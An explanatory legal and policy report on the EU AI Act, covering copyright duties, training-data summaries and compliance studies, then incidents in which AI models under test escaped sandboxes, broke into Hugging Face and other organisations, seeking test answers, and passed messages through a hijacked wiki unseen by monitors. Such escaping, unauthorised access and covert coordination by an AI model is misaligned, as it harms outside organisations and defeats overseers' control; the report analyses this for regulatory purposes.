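1. write its copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date, and make named people or teams responsible for it
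2. crawl only content it can lawfully access, which means not getting around paywalls and staying away from sites that EU courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers
3. identify and follow machine-readable opt-outs when it crawls the web
4. reduce the risk of infringing outputs, by using technical safeguards against reproducing training content and by banning infringing uses in its terms
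5. name a contact for rightsholders, accept complaints electronically, and deal with them fairly and within a reasonable time

The third measure causes the most trouble. It requires a signatory's crawler, the software that collects web pages, to read and follow robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists the pages crawlers should not visit. This works well for a newspaper, which controls its own site, but much less well for a photographer whose pictures appear on 500 other people's websites, because only the owners of those sites can edit the files.

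The Code partly addresses this problem. Signatories also agree to follow protocols that standards organisations have adopted, and other widely used ones that are "generally agreed" through discussions at EU level. But there is still no list of the generally agreed protocols. According to the technology industry's account, given by De Champris (2026) in *Copyright & AI*, the Commission asked for views in early 2026 and hoped to settle the list in two workshops, but postponed the second after participants disagreed at the first, in June.

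The industry particularly dislikes two of the seven candidates, TDMRep and CAWG. French publishers developed TDMRep. CAWG puts the opt-out in a file's metadata, the hidden information stored with an image or document. De Champris objects that people can alter metadata, that websites routinely remove it, and that it doesn't reliably show who owns a work. De Champris would leave the matter to international bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

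These objections show that an owner may have opted out even when a label is missing. They are a weaker reason to ignore a label that is present. Someone could falsely label another person's work, but the main effect would be slightly less training data for some models. The cost of checking billions of files is a better argument, though a common standard would reduce that cost. Even *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded policy brief that defends the opt-out system, concludes that the system needs standardised, machine-readable opt-outs to work.

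Suppose Tamarack, the invented Canadian company, copied a magazine's articles in March 2025 and the magazine opted out in January 2026. The Code covers opt-outs that exist when the crawler visits, but neither the Code nor the directive clearly settles whether Tamarack can use its old copies to train its next model.

The crawling measures also apply only to crawlers that a signatory runs itself or has someone else run for it. Many companies download ready-made datasets too, such as Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. A provider that relied entirely on such datasets could comply with these measures without checking any opt-outs. Its training-content summary would still have to describe the opt-outs that it or, where applicable, its dataset suppliers respected.

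To answer the AI Office's question well, a provider would need to show evidence that it follows its policy. Tamarack might report that its crawler reads robots.txt before every visit, and that it skipped 1.1 million of the 9.1 million domains it tried because their owners had opted out. It might add that a filter stops the model from reproducing long passages of its training text, and give test results showing how often the filter fails. It could also report that it received 212 complaints from rightsholders, upheld 31, and removed those works from its next training set. Companies that have not signed the Copyright chapter, such as Meta and xAI, could give the same kind of evidence.

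### The template, part by part

Unlike the Code, the template for the training-content summary is mandatory. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the summary into general information, data sources and data processing.

| Part of the template | What the provider must disclose | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.2 Provider and model | Contact details, model versions, any model it modified, EU launch date | |
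| 1.3 Training data overall | Types of data, a size band for each, kinds of content, languages, latest collection date | Exact size and the mix of sources |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether it licensed data from rightsholders, and of what type; a description of other private datasets | Names of licensors, and of datasets that are not publicly known |
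| 2.3 Crawled data | Names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, kinds of website, and the top 10% of domains | Other domains, individual pages and works |
| 2.4 User data | Whether it trained on users' prompts or on data from its other services, and which services | Personal information |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Which AI models produced data for training | |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description, for example of books it scanned | |
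| 3.1 Opt-outs | Whether it signed the Code, and which opt-out protocols it respected | |
| 3.2 Illegal content | A general description of how it removed such content | Internal practices and trade secrets |

The size bands are very wide. For text, they are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so a company that used 2 billion tokens would tick the same box as one that used 9 trillion.

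A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of the same type that the provider used. For crawled data, the provider ranks domains by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular unlisted domain.

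The summary covers all content used at any stage of training, whether or not it is protected by copyright. It does not have to cover material that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on it. A news publisher may care just as much about that use, because people may read a chatbot's paraphrase of today's article instead of visiting the publisher's site.

A provider must publish the summary on its own website and wherever it distributes the model, no later than the day it places the model on the EU market. If it keeps training the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. One summary can cover several models only if the content would be the same for all of them.

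Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their training data summaries. They can leave out information that no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as they state and justify the gaps. The European Commission does not offer this option for newer models, so poor record-keeping does not excuse a gap in the summary for a model launched in 2026.

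### What a completed summary might look like

Suppose Tamarack has signed the Code and is filling in the template for its large model, which it trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its main entries might read as follows.

| Part | Tamarack's entry |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | Tamarack Large 1.0, placed on the EU market on 9 June 2026. Not based on another model. |
| 1.3 | Text, more than 10 trillion tokens: news, books, scientific papers, forums and computer code. Mostly English and French, with smaller amounts in 20 other EU languages. Latest data from March 2026. |
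| 2.1 | Common Crawl, all snapshots from January 2023 to June 2025 (link). One public collection of computer code (link). About 40 smaller text collections, including encyclopaedias and novels, some of them under copyright. |
| 2.2 | Licensed data: yes, text. Other private data: court documents from a data broker, in English and German, with some personal data. |
| 2.3 | Crawler: TamarackBot, used to collect training data from February 2024 to November 2025. It follows robots.txt and does not enter paywalled pages. It visited news sites, blogs, forums and government sites. A file listing 800,000 domains is available to download. |
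| 2.4 | User prompts: no. Data from other services: no. |
| 2.5 | Yes, text, from an unreleased Tamarack model trained on the sources in parts 2.1 to 2.3. |
| 2.6 | Sample answers written by contractors. |
| 3.1 | Signatory: yes. Tamarack followed robots.txt when crawling. Common Crawl's crawler also follows robots.txt, and Tamarack removed sites that had opted out by June 2025. |
| 3.2 | Tamarack blocked known piracy sites and used filters to remove child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. |

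The list of domains is long because Tamarack's crawler took content from 8 million of them. A medium-sized company would need to list only 1,000, but Tamarack's turnover of EUR 200 million is almost certainly too high for it to qualify as one.

Even a summary this complete can omit the information a rightsholder most wants. Suppose Tamarack's public datasets total 6 trillion tokens, which makes the 3% threshold 180 billion. A free online collection of 200,000 pirated books, at about 130,000 tokens each, contains only 26 billion, so Tamarack would not have to name it. The collection would be one of the "40 smaller text collections", and the template only suggests saying whether those contain copyrighted works.

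### How many companies have published summaries?

For most of the first year, the largest developers published no training data summaries using the template. In December 2025, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the European think tank Open Future, found no meaningful summaries for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral 3, although OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all signed the Code. By January, the Commission was questioning whether leading companies were complying, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

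The first systematic study, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, dates from the same month. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for summaries using search engines, AI search tools and the developers' own pages. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but four from other developers, plus a similar document from Microsoft that did not claim to be a summary under the Act.

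The researchers then graded all five documents against 242 criteria, such as whether the provider had given its name and whether an answer was clear. They scored each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave more weight to the important ones. They combined these into one score for transparency (clear, complete, consistent and correct information) and another for usefulness (information that people can find, understand and act on).

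| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

In its document, Microsoft did not answer whether it had trained Phi-4 on public data. It wrote instead that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Phi-4 came out before August 2025, though, so Microsoft was not yet required to provide a training data summary for it.

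These scores don't measure legal compliance. The researchers chose the weights themselves and counted the template's optional fields as mandatory, so a summary could meet every requirement and still lose marks. One person scored the summaries and a second checked the scores, which is less rigorous than two people scoring separately. Bria AI also had an easier task because it trains only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

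In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article on Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not yet published a summary using the template. On 24 March, an AI Office official complained publicly that larger providers had hesitated to share information, including through the mandatory summary, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

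Many companies published their summaries just before or soon after enforcement began. By 7 August, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group in Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab, had found 39 summaries and estimated that about 20 models still lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab gave the summaries an average grade of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

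The lab found the same gaps again and again:

- No provider had listed the domains it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this.
- Most said they used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody could work out which pages they had used.
- Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. A website owner who doesn't know a crawler's name can't block it.
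- Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.
- OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The missing domain lists are the clearest of these failings, because checking whether a company that crawled the web published its list requires no judgement about how much detail is enough.

The lab found 20 models without a published summary. These can belong to at most 20 companies, but the AI Office wrote to more than 30 in August. Unless the lab had overlooked many models, at least ten recipients had presumably published a summary and got a letter because they had not answered the informal questions.

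By early December the number of summaries had roughly doubled to 80, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. In August the lab had found only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published theirs. The letters probably contributed, since Virkkunen has said that some went to Chinese companies, but the start of enforcement may have been enough on its own. Some of the increase comes from older models. Microsoft has published summaries for several, including Phi-1 and Phi-2 from 2023, well ahead of the 2027 deadline.

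The number of models without a summary also rose, from about 20 to 46. Of the 46, 14 are Google's. The lab calls its list preliminary, and Google could argue that the summaries it publishes for whole families of models already cover some of the 14.

The number of summaries has grown more than their quality has improved. Of the 64 summaries the lab had graded by December, ten earned a B+ or better on both measures. They came from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, Bria AI, Hugging Face and Domyn, all far smaller than the leading American labs. All 17 graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness.

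So a lack of money or staff can't explain the thin summaries. A likelier reason is that small developers risk less by publishing a full summary, because many of them train on public or licensed data and face few lawsuits.

### Is the summary too coarse, or already too revealing?

Rightsholders' supporters have argued since before the template existed that a useful summary needs much more detail. CSPLA (2024), a report from the French culture ministry's advisory council on copyright, concluded that the Act does not rule out a list of the protected works a company used. The Commission decided not to require such a list, reasoning that Article 53(1)(d) requires only a "summary", which recital 107 describes as "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed.

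Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* says the template reflects many of Open Future's proposals, but criticises the Commission for replacing exact figures on dataset size and composition with broad ranges. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, points out that providers have to list only the most relevant domains. Small online publishers will often fall outside the top 10%, and they are also the least able to afford a lawsuit to find out more.

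In *Like Company v Google*, Advocate General Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, as the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* explains. Outsiders can rarely get such evidence. A complete summary would have helped Like Company only if its site was among the top 10% of domains, and even then it would not have shown which articles Google used.

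Providers reply that a detailed account of training data would give away trade secrets. xAI has challenged a similar California law in court, though that law requires only a high-level summary of training data. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), xAI claims that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court rejected the challenge in March, and xAI is appealing.

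The trade-secrets argument is strong for some information and weak for the rest. A company can gain an advantage from how it filters its data and how much of each source it uses, and the template doesn't require it to disclose either. A crawler's name is not a secret, since legitimate crawlers identify themselves to every site they visit. A competitor would learn very little from knowing which version of Common Crawl a company used.

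Trade secrecy also doesn't justify withholding information the template requires. The Commission says it already weighed trade secrets against rightsholders' interests when it decided what each field should contain. A provider that objects to the result can try to challenge the template in court.

Fear of lawsuits probably explains more of the silence than fear of competitors. Orr argues that copyright litigation has given developers a reason to be vague about their training data. In July a US court approved a settlement in which Anthropic will pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,100 for each of nearly 500,000 works, according to Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*. The case involved books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. The maximum fine for publishing no summary is EUR 300 million for a company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion, so a company that had obtained training data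 in a similar way might prefer to risk the fine than disclose it.

The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* also warns that the summaries could inadvertently create legal exposure for providers. That is a real disadvantage for providers, but a poor reason to allow vague summaries, because the Act's stated purpose in requiring them is to help people enforce their rights, and some people will do so by suing.

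Orr thinks that even a more detailed list of training data would leave out why a company chose the data and how it filtered them. Biga, by contrast, argues that copyright still applies to what a model produces, so the law can also protect authors after training. That helps a songwriter whose lyrics a chatbot recites, but not an illustrator whose style a model has learned, because copyright doesn't protect style.

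On 10 March, the European Parliament voted for new rules to protect creative works from AI training, as Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) reported. The vote did not change any provider's duties.

### What the AI Office can and cannot decide

The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, demand corrections and fine a provider that doesn't comply. It can also check that a provider has a copyright policy and judge whether it is adequate. But the European Commission has ruled out work-by-work assessments and checks on whether a provider used specific content. Individual copyright disputes go to national courts rather than to the AI Office, and rightsholders have to prove there that the provider used their work and infringed their rights.

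This leaves a grey area when a provider ignores many opt-outs. Suppose the owners of 40,000 websites had server logs showing that Tamarack's crawler disregarded their robots.txt files. Tamarack could argue that Article 53(1)(c) only requires it to "put in place" a policy, which it did. This argument is weak because the policy must be "to identify and comply with" opt-outs, and a policy that nobody follows doesn't identify or comply with them. The AI Office could reject the argument based on the pattern of ignored opt-outs, without deciding whether Tamarack infringed the copyright in any one article.

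A provider could satisfy the AI Office and still lose in court. On 31 July a Munich court ruled that Suno, an American AI music company, had infringed German copyright even though it did all its training in the United States. According to Wright, the court held that the model itself stored protected songs, which counted as copying. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for musicians, had won a similar case against OpenAI in November 2025, and OpenAI has appealed. Neither a copyright policy nor a complete summary of training data would answer a claim that a model stores protected works.

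Recital 106 of the AI Act states that any provider placing a model on the EU market should have a copyright policy that meets EU standards, wherever it trained the model. This is meant to stop companies from gaining an unfair advantage by training in countries with weaker copyright rules. The courts will have to decide whether European copyright law itself applies to copying done outside the EU, for example in Texas.

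The August letters may give the AI Office much better information than the public has, but confidentiality rules prevent it from simply passing the answers on to rightsholders. A publisher that suspects a company used its articles can ask the company, which may decline to answer. The publisher can also ask a court to order disclosure under the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, but it generally has to bring an infringement case first and show enough evidence to justify the request.

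## Safety incidents in testing, and whether the questions reach unreleased models

In 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. The AI Office has since sent both companies questions about the incidents. The companies have a serious defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, but it is much stronger against a fine than against a request for information.

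### What happened

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was and reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, and the models left their sandbox to look for the test answers. The OECD's automated summary, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), adds that the models got into four other platforms.

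Anthropic disclosed later in July that a Claude model under test had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and the company found a fourth case in August.

Two more OpenAI incidents from the spring became public in September. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, in about 18,000 posts. In the other, agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI says the agents did harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the rest.

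### What the companies told the AI Office

| Incident | When the company's role became public | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 21 July | An incident report from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's break-ins | Late July | Advance notice; unclear whether Anthropic filed a formal report |
| OpenAI and the German wiki | Early September | Disputed |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | 11 September | No formal report by 18 September |

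On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission of incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. This presumably means OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face incident by 21 July. The exact date matters because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

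Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which relies on Reuters, says explicitly that the report was about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident.

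Regnier may have been referring on 7 September to the earlier report about Hugging Face, and some journalists may have thought he meant one about the wiki. His published quotations fit either version. He said incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI, but he did not say when the report had arrived.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

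### When a company has to report an incident

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

An incident counts as serious only if it leads to one of the grave harms listed in Article 3(49). Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds it hard to fit the wiki case under any of them. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agents filling an abandoned website with messages falls far short of serious harm to property.

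The Hugging Face breach is a better candidate, since the agents disrupted a working business and took data from it, but Article 3(49) does not mention hacking. The Code of Practice is clearer, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Suppose Tamarack learns on 5 October that its model has broken into a hospital's network. If Tamarack has signed the Code, its first report is due by 10 October. If the model had only posted messages on an abandoned forum, Tamarack would probably not have to report it. But it should still keep a record, because the Code requires signatories to consider near misses when they assess risks.

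Companies have an incentive to read the threshold narrowly, since a report can look like a confession. To reduce this incentive, the Code states that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis thinks this assurance may explain why OpenAI would report an incident below the threshold. Euractiv, however, believes that OpenAI did not report the wiki and may be applying a fairly narrow reading. Both inferences are weak until it is clear what OpenAI filed.

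A bigger weakness is that a company can report only what it notices. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI's monitoring did not detect its agents sharing ways to get around their restrictions. Staff discovered this roughly two months later, while investigating an unrelated outage. Outside researchers uncovered the wiki and RubyGems incidents.

### Which questions concern the incidents

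In its August letters, the AI Office asked about security in general, and probably about whether a model can break out of its environment. The summer's incidents probably influenced that question, but nothing public suggests that the office asked about any particular incident.

The questions about specific incidents came in the autumn. Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests over the break-ins, and other reporting supports this. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg's sources also dated the requests to October and said the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether any victims were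 based in the EU.

In November the news outlet Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked the two companies for additional information, as Uuk summarises. The questions covered four subjects:

| What the Commission asked | Why it matters under the Act |
|---|---|
| How many incidents occurred | The company may have failed to report some of them under Article 55(1)(c) |
| Where the EU was affected | Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks at EU level |
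| How the company changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices | A company that learned nothing from an incident is probably not mitigating the risk |
| Whether new models are technically harder to monitor | If they are, the company may miss future incidents |

These questions were separate from the August letters. It is less clear whether they were a new round or a fuller account of the October requests. "Additional" suggests a new round, but it could also mean in addition to what the companies had volunteered.

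Both companies have replied, but their replies are not public. In early December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". Bloomberg's sources said the Commission was nevertheless preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or January.

OpenAI has publicly answered one of the November questions in part. On 16 September it announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment incidents faster and disclosed several more cases. The framework changes OpenAI's practice, but mostly after an incident has happened. The AI Office would also need to know what now stops a model from leaving its sandbox.

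### The argument that the Act does not apply

The case against the AI Office has three premises:

1. The duties of model providers apply only to models that a company has placed on the EU market.
2. The Act excludes models used for research, development or testing before that point.
3. The models in these incidents were still in testing.

If all three are true, the companies had no duty under the Act to assess the risks of these models, secure them or report what they did.

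Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews, "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Küsters, who works at the think tank Centre for European Policy (cep), thinks the Hugging Face breach likely falls outside the incident-reporting duty, and regards that as a serious gap in the law. Zhang Ying, writing in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), makes the same argument as Scannell from the Act's definitions, but says there is substantial room for interpretation.

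Virkkunen says the Act "covers the whole life cycle of these models", according to The News International. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

### Do the duties apply only to released models?

The Act's definitions support this premise, because Article 55 applies to providers and a company is a provider only if it places a model on the market. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been providers for years because of their other models, so the question is whether their duties extend to models they have not released.

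Some of the Act's duties clearly apply to models before release. Tamarack, for example, had to notify the Commission about its large model in December 2025, six months before it first sold access.

Article 55(1)(b) also requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of models, as well as from their release and use. Recital 115 similarly describes the duty to report serious incidents as covering those caused by the "development or use" of a model. This counts against Küsters' view that Article 55(1)(c) covers only models already on the market.

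The companies could reply that "development" here means flaws that arise before release and do harm afterwards, such as dangerous knowledge a model picks up from its training data. That is a reasonable reading of Article 55(1)(b). It fits the recital less well, but a recital can only help interpret a duty, not create one.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 take the broader view, treating a model's life cycle as starting with its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge amount of data. Any later development of the model by the provider, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they gave companies a year's notice of how the Commission reads the law.

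The Code also calls for signatories to manage risks during development. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, so they would find it awkward to argue that development is outside the AI Office's remit. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act, and the AI Office can fine a company only for breaching the Act itself.

### Does the exclusion cover a model that escapes?

Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping from the definition of a general-purpose AI model until a company places them on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts the work done on models before release, including testing.

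An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its testing environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains well why a regulator should care, but it has little basis in the text. Neither provision makes an exception for escapes. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others, and a model that breaks out of a sandbox has not been supplied to anyone. Scannell rightly called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

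Article 2(8) contains one relevant exception, for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accidental break-in hardly fits that definition, though deliberately giving an experimental agent access to the live internet would come closer.

Bloomberg's sources described a better argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the company breached its obligations before the models escaped, when it underestimated what they might do. The AI Office would not have to show that an escape is a kind of release, but it would still have to show that Article 55(1)(b) applies to development despite Article 2(8).

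Courts often resolve such conflicts by applying the more specific rule. Article 55(1)(b) is more specific because it deals only with the most dangerous models and mentions their development. That gives the Commission a slightly better case than Scannell allows, at least for models a company intends to release. But Article 2(8) is broad and plainly worded, and no court has ruled on the conflict.

Virkkunen's claim that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle is hard to reconcile with her official's promise not to enforce it during testing. If the Act fully covered testing, the AI Office would not have to wait for a model to escape before enforcing it.

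### Were the models really unreleased?

The OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face breach were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology companies, points out that Sol is a released product available in Europe. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, the same month as the breach.

If Sol was already on the EU market when it took part, the exclusion no longer covered it, even for in-house testing. If Sol launched a few days later, OpenAI could argue that it was still exempt at the time.

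OpenAI has said that an internal research model it never released was mainly responsible, according to The Next Web. This helps OpenAI, but a smaller role for Sol could still be enough to trigger the duties, so it is important to know exactly what each model did.

Euronews described the model involved in the Anthropic incidents only as a recent one and did not say whether customers could already use it.

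A model's origins may matter as much as its release date. Zhang notes that companies usually build their most advanced models by improving existing ones. Under the Commission's guidelines, two versions that share a pre-training run are stages of one model. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a released product, the Commission could argue that it was never a separate, unreleased model. OpenAI could answer that this applies a rule meant for updates too broadly, and that a version with much stronger abilities is in practice a different model.

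### Why the AI Office can still ask

A company may have to answer the AI Office's questions about a model even if it has no other duties for that model, because Article 91 covers any information the Commission needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. Released and unreleased models often share the same staff, servers and security rules, so an escape from one sandbox is strong evidence of how safe the others are.

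The AI Office also needs facts to decide whether the exclusion applies. It can't judge whether Sol was on the market when it attacked Hugging Face without asking when OpenAI launched it and when the attack happened. A company that refused to answer on the grounds that the Act does not apply would be assuming what the questions are meant to find out.

The AI Office could not use Article 91 to demand a full account of every experiment a company runs, because most of that would have no bearing on compliance. A company that has never placed a model on the EU market is not a provider, so Article 91 does not apply to it, even if its research is dangerous.

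OpenAI and Anthropic could object to a fine on the basis of timing, as well as the research exclusion. The Commission gained the power to fine only on 2 August 2026, after the incidents they disclosed in July, and EU law generally forbids punishing conduct with penalties that did not apply when it occurred. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a breach continued after that date, for example because a company still had not corrected a bad risk assessment. This may be one reason it asked what the companies had changed.

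### Four cases

The answers depend on the kind of model. In each row, the model is assumed to be powerful enough to count as having systemic risk and to have broken into another organisation's systems during a test.

| Model | Can the AI Office ask about it? | Do the Article 55 duties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A released model tested in-house | Yes | Yes |
| An early version of a later release | Yes | Probably, but disputed |
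| A model used only internally | Yes, if the company has other models on the market | Depends on the use |
| A model never released or put to use | Yes, if relevant to the company's other duties | Probably not |

Suppose Tamarack tests its large model in-house in September 2026, three months after release, and the model breaks into a hospital's network. The exclusion ended when the model was released in June, so Tamarack must deal with the risk and, if the harm is serious enough, report the incident. These duties apply even though the model was running in a sandbox and no customer was using it.

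**An early version of a later release.** If the escape happened in April 2026, two months before the release, the Commission would treat the April version as the same model and apply the duty to assess and mitigate risks. Scannell and Küsters would say the exclusion still covered that version.

The Commission has the better argument here because Tamarack had already notified it of the model and planned to sell the model. The Commission's case is weaker if it claims that Tamarack had to report the incident in April. But even if Tamarack didn't have to report it then, it can't ignore the escape when it releases the model in June. It needs an adequate risk assessment by then, and one that omits a recent break-in would not be adequate.

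Tamarack might use a stronger model only internally, to write software and clean training data. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover a model that is essential to a product offered to others, so the duties would probably apply if Tamarack could not run its chatbot without the internal model.

The harder case is a model that Tamarack uses only for tasks such as summarising its own meetings. Under recital 97, the exception does not extend to models with systemic risk, so on a literal reading the duties would cover this model too. Tamarack could reply that the recital can't replace the requirement, in the Act's definitions, that a provider place a model on the market. A court could easily accept that argument.

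The AI Office's case is weakest for a model that was never released or put to use, and that may be the best description of the main model in the Hugging Face breach. If Tamarack trains an experimental model from scratch, tests it and deletes it, both exclusions apply on a plain reading. Tamarack might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, though it is doubtful that a company's commercial research qualifies.

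The AI Office could get around this by showing that the experimental model shared a pre-training run with a model on the market, or by arguing that Tamarack's duties as a provider of other models include the risks of developing this one. The wording of Article 55(1)(b) leaves room for the second argument, but a court might well reject it because accepting it would extend a duty about particular models to everything a company develops.

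Küsters argues that the gap is structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before release. He draws a comparison with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. He wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents from pre-release testing, through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism.

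Changing the Code would be the quickest way to close the gap for companies that sign it. But neither the Code nor guidance can override Article 2(8), so a company that refused to report could still win in court. Only amending the Act would close the gap for certain. Lawmakers could do this without regulating every experiment, for instance by requiring a report whenever a model under test gets into someone else's systems.
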